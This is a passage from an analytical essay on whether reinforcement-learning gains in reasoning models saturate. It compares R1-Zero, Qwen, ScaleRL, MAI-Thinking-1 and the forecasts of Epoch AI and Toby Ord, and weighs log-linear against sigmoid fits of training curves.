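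Several different curves fit these two endpoints. If the score rose in a straight line, it was 77.6 halfway through, and another 170 steps would bring it to 100.1, which is impossible. If it followed a log-linear curve from the first step, it was 83.1 halfway through, and another 170 steps would add 2 points. It could also have reached 85 by step 60 and stayed there. The team's description of consistent improvement counts against such a plateau, but readers cannot check that description without the scores in between.

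Qwen3's RL run took 170 steps and R1-Zero's took 10,400, but this difference would show a 60-fold gain in efficiency only if a step meant the same thing in both papers.

| Run | Steps | Answers per step | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million |
| Qwen3-4B, Zhang and colleagues | 460 | 1,024 | 0.47 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 170 | not given | not given |

The Qwen3 report says the run used a large batch and many answers per question, but gives no figure for either. With 512 answers per step, the run would have used 87,000 answers, about a sixtieth of R1-Zero's total. With 8,192, the size of one of DeepSeek's sampling rounds, it would have used 1.4 million, about a quarter of R1-Zero's total. With eight answers to each of the 3,995 questions at every step, it would have used 5.4 million, slightly more than R1-Zero.

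The starting points also differ. R1-Zero began RL as a base model at 15.6%, while Qwen3 began at 70.1% because the team had first fine-tuned it on long solutions, using QwQ-32B to generate candidates. QwQ-32B had already been trained with RL, and Qwen3's 170 steps don't include that earlier training.

### Curves in later Qwen papers

Qwen's papers on training methods include the training curves that its model announcements lack. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) plots training reward and scores on three benchmarks, including AIME 2024, for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Its method, GSPO, clips differently from GRPO. GRPO compares old and new probabilities token by token, while GSPO averages the comparison over the whole answer, then keeps or drops that answer as a unit. In the plots, GSPO reaches higher scores than GRPO for the same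 compute.

The paper reports that GSPO can deliver "continuous performance improvement" through more compute, regularly updated questions and longer answers. Updating the questions and lengthening the answers both change the recipe, so the continued gains do not rule out saturation when compute increases and the recipe stays fixed.

GRPO could also fail outright on such models. About 10% of the subnetworks that process a given answer change after a single update, which makes the token-by-token comparison erratic. Some runs collapsed, and the team could not rescue them by returning to an earlier checkpoint, adjusting the clipping range, allowing longer answers or switching questions. Such a collapse is a failure of the algorithm, so the highest score before it should not be taken as an estimate of a performance ceiling.

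By 2026 Qwen was also applying RL to software agents. *SWE-Universe* (2026) includes a curve for a model of the same size on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software problems in several programming languages. The score rises from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. A peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so it tends to overstate the model's true score. For Qwen3.5, a general model released in 2026, Qwen advertises RL "scaled across million-agent environments", which describes the amount and variety of training but not how scores responded to it.

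The most informative Qwen curves come from December 2025. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They tested it on 90 competition problems with 32 answers to each, which gives much less noisy scores than AIME 2024 alone. Most laboratories sample answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. When the team removed its correction for this mismatch, entropy dropped sharply and training collapsed. In this case a numerical error caused the fall in entropy, so the remedy was to restore the correction, and a looser clip would not have addressed the cause.

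Training also collapsed when the team made several updates from each round of answers, unless they kept the clip and reused the subnetworks chosen during sampling. The clip already had a loose upper bound of 0.27, close to DAPO's. Once training was stable, different versions of the recipe reached similar peak scores.

The team then fine-tuned one small model on solutions from three different reasoning models and gave each version the same RL. All three finished at similar scores. Zheng, Lin and colleagues conclude that, with long enough training, a given base model ends up in about the same place largely regardless of the initial fine-tuning. The base model may have set that limit, but the three runs also shared an algorithm, a length cap of 65,536 tokens and a kind of training problem, and any of these could have held them to the same level. The earlier jump from 30 to 50 on Qwen2.5-32B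 shows that changing the recipe can greatly change a single base model's final score.

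## The argument over saturation in 2025 and 2026

The runs described so far could not show what ten or a hundred times more RL compute would bring. Forecasters in 2025 therefore relied heavily on two charts from OpenAI, a closed laboratory. OpenAI released one with the preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the other with o3 in April 2025. Both plot AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points lie close to a straight line. OpenAI did not publish the recipe or the absolute amount of compute.

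### Epoch AI's forecast

In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Epoch AI asked how long laboratories could keep multiplying their RL compute. OpenAI had said that o3, which came out four months after the full version of o1, used ten times as much training compute as o1. At that pace, RL compute would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs of any kind, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

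To connect this forecast about compute budgets to ability, Epoch AI read OpenAI's closed charts and R1-Zero's open figure as roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Compute that grows tenfold every four months goes through three such increases a year. At fourfold a year, it goes through only 0.6 of one, so it would add a fifth as many points per year. R1-Zero's figure is weak support for the log-linear reading because it plots accuracy against steps, not compute.

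Epoch AI had no compute figure for o1, so it started from DeepSeek-R1 instead. It put that model's RL at about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, or 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. This estimate came from the January calculation, which assumed 128 times too many answers per step. Khatri and colleagues give R1-Zero's actual RL as 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, which is about a fifth of Epoch AI's percentage. The gap is much smaller than 128-fold, probably because chips run far below full speed while sampling long answers, so GPU-hours do not fall in proportion to the number of operations.

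This error has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months, starting from a fifth of the assumed level delays the crossover by two to four months. The bigger uncertainty is whether R1 was a good stand-in for o1.

Epoch AI thought it very likely that o3 had not reached a ceiling, and did not predict one. But it warned that laboratories might run short of suitable problems and that gains might not spread far beyond mathematics and code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more optimistic in January 2025, writing that laboratories were "still very early on the scaling curve" for RL. Epoch AI treats Amodei's view of other companies' models as a guess informed by Anthropic's own data, which outsiders cannot check.

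### Ord's comparison with inference

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), used the same OpenAI charts to argue that more RL compute improves performance only a little. He compared OpenAI's curve for RL compute with its curve for inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions, mostly by reasoning at greater length.

| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
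|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |

RL's slope is about half as steep as that of inference, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. The RL figure is rounded up, since the two slopes in the table give 4,300 and 7,400 times.

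Ord then extends the comparison to pre-training. In two earlier estimates, 1,000 times more inference has about the same effect as 100 times more pre-training, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Doubling the number of tenfold increases from three to six gives 1,000,000 times more RL compute for a similar step. This is the weakest part of the argument because it combines two rough conversions. Using o1's measured slope of 16.5 points instead of 15 lowers the answer to about 285,000.

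The economic argument is stronger. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only about 9% to total training compute, but once RL matches pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had matched its pre-training compute in July 2025. Ord expects 10 or 100 times more RL to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which gains will no longer be cheap.

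Ord argues that RL will become too expensive to scale while more of it would still improve accuracy, not that accuracy will have hit a ceiling. He takes the straight lines to be the middle of a larger S-curve and does not estimate where it ends.

### What the comparison leaves out

Extra inference improves a given model's score only up to some level, and RL may raise that level, so Ord's exchange rate between the two may not hold everywhere. If it did, using 100 times as many tokens could replace a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. That is hard to believe given how little GPT-4o gained on AIME from voting over 64 answers, although GPT-4o is only a rough stand-in for a reasoning model before RL.

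Ord accepts part of this. Comparing two of Anthropic's Claude models, Ord attributes most of the improvement to reasoning about 30 times longer, which RL had made worthwhile. The remaining concern is cost, since a laboratory pays for training once but for long answers every time someone uses the model. Whether that stops progress depends on how much users value the harder tasks, which training curves don't measure.

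Experiments with repeated sampling show mixed results on whether RL raises the limit. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B's share fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2024, though its pass@1 doubled. Its share rose from 76.7% to 83.3% on AIME 2025, and from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Each AIME change amounts to two problems. Sampling many separate answers also uses compute differently from generating one long answer, so these results only partly test the objection.

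The other main objection is that the slope may not last. Ord links the slope to how little information RL extracts from each unit of compute, less than a ten-thousandth of what pre-training does. A constant inefficiency of that size would shift the curve four orders of magnitude to the right without flattening it. The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training. This can happen when answers get longer, and the slope would halve if length rose in proportion to the number of steps. A recipe that kept answers short would avoid this, though it might lose accuracy in other ways.

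Ord cites later models as confirmation. OpenAI's o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. Each reduction matches what Ord's rate predicts for a tenfold increase in RL. However, the tenfold increase is an assumption for GPT-5, which may also have improved for reasons unrelated to RL. The evidence consists of a few curves from one company, mostly on one competition, and experiments with open recipes show how much such curves can change.

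### ScaleRL and its ceilings

The largest of those experiments is ScaleRL, an October 2025 project by Khatri and colleagues, done mostly at Meta. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. The team tried each design choice in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones, and tested the result in runs of 16,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a sigmoid to accuracy on the 1,000 held-out questions, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when accuracy rose too fast to fit the curve.

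They also trained the same model with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral (from the French company Mistral) and MiniMax-M1 (from the Chinese company MiniMax). ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length cap. The competing recipes were reconstructions, and the DAPO version, for example, dropped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong without replacing them, and used a larger batch to compensate. The comparison ranks recipes on one small model, so it does not show where DeepSeek's or DAPO's own runs would have levelled off.

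Even 0.61 is not the limit of ScaleRL, as the team's longer runs show.

| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 768 answers per step | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 answers per step | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Length cap of 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch and the longer cap raise the ceiling, but training takes more than four times as long to reach the halfway point. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curves put the standard run at 70% of its eventual gain and the large-batch run at 15%. A laboratory comparing the two at that point would have picked the standard run, even though its ceiling is lower.

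The 100,000-hour run, which used the larger batch, is the best test of the method. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. But according to the fitted curve, the run had made 93% of its predicted total gain by the halfway mark and 98% by the end, so the second half added at most about three points. This is good evidence that the run had levelled off, but much weaker evidence that the method can forecast a large rise from an early stretch of training.

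The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. Both fits included a stretch where the power law does not apply, because the run did not reach its midpoint until about 11,000 hours. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 from either starting point. The team's search limited the sigmoid's ceiling to at most 0.80, but the fitted value was well below that limit.

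### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that some changes raise the fitted ceiling while others mostly affect how fast a run approaches it. Besides batch size, length cap and model size, the largest effects came from numerical precision and the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates. Runs using CISPO, the loss from MiniMax-M1, reached a much higher ceiling than runs using DAPO's loss. CISPO uses every token but limits how much each one counts, whereas DAPO's loss ignores rewarded tokens past the clip. Within DAPO's loss, increasing the clip's upper bound raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. Dropping questions the model already got right at least 90% of the time also helped.

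Changing how the advantages were scaled made little difference to the ceiling. Letting the sampling chips keep running during weight updates mainly made training faster.

This division depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team reversed one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL recipe, every fitted ceiling stayed within the 0.02 error margin. Even going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision mostly slowed learning. Several of the changes probably fix overlapping problems, so a recipe with most of them can do without any single one. Higher precision still helped on the larger model, where small numerical errors seem to do more harm.

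A ceiling of this kind also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The score is an average over questions drawn from the same collection as the training set, with one attempt at a time and a limit of about 14,000 tokens. An average of 0.61 could come from a model that nearly always solves 61% of the questions and almost never solves the others. Such a model might still be improving on other kinds of problems, or might solve more of these questions with a higher token limit. Khatri and colleagues found that held-out scores and benchmark scores tended to rise together, but they leave open how well the learning generalizes. Scout overtook the small model with a sixth of the small model's RL compute, so the small model's ceiling was not a limit on RL in general.

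### Longer runs

Other teams kept accuracy rising by intervening during training. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues report that the team kept the run stable with a drift penalty, periodic resets and entropy controls, and that the model rivaled larger ones on some benchmarks. ScaleRL's longest run later took 7,400 steps.

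The strongest claim for sustained gains came in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reports log-linear improvement over "many thousands of steps" for a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active per token. The model's training before RL included no worked reasoning, much like R1-Zero's. The report plots rising scores on AIME 2025 and on hard programming problems for a version trained on science, mathematics and competitive coding. The curve for a separate version, trained mainly on software tasks, also rises. The finished model, which combines these two with a third version trained for helpfulness and safety, scores 97.0% on AIME 2025.

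Microsoft AI added several remedies for the problems of earlier runs to its recipe. It sampled 128 answers per question and trained only on questions that the model got right between 10% and 80% of the time, so nearly every question gave a useful training signal. It also automatically widened or narrowed the clipping range to keep entropy near a target. The training set had more than five million problems, about a hundred times as many as ScaleRL's.

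The team also changed the run during training. It doubled the length cap four times, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and removed the length penalty in the last stage. When training collapsed, going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the damage to the weights had begun many steps before the scores fell. The team instead took about a million correct solutions from the run, fine-tuned the pre-RL model on them, and resumed RL from there. It used the same procedure to move the run onto newer base models, so the single rising curve in the plot covers several models.

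The curve is therefore good evidence that a well-funded laboratory can keep scores rising for a long time, but it doesn't show much about what a fixed recipe would do. The nearly straight line could consist of several shorter curves that each flatten toward a ceiling, with a higher limit on answer length or a better base model starting the next. The climb also fits Ord's account in one respect, since the later gains came when the model was allowed to write answers up to 16 times longer. The model already scores 97% on AIME 2025, so further results on that benchmark can barely show whether the log-linear trend continues.

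Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, but Cheng and colleagues note that these were gains in training scores, which can rise without much improvement on new problems.

### Two formulas on the same run

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested the log-linear and sigmoid formulas directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 coding problems in a second run. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which brought the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

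Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fit closely. R-squared, the share of the variation in scores a formula explains, ranged from 0.845 to 0.987 on single benchmarks, so the paper's overall figure, above 0.99, can hold only for scores averaged over benchmarks. The paper also includes a mathematical argument for why both fit. In a simplified model where RL shifts a language model toward reasoning strategies that work, either formula closely matches progress over a limited range.

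The two formulas' predictions diverged only in the additional steps. There, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run with added coding problems followed the sigmoid on several benchmarks and on the average. Although its curve was flattening, the second run scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 at step 200, compared with 33.1% for the mathematics run, so a steeper curve did not indicate a better recipe.

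Predictions for mathematics held up well to about twice the fitted compute, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. Ord's argument concerns much larger increases in compute, from 10 to 1,000,000 times. The estimated ceilings were unstable even within the fitted range. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid gives a ceiling of 48.5% when the horizontal axis is GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the remaining gain would be about 12 points under the first estimate and about 1 under the second.
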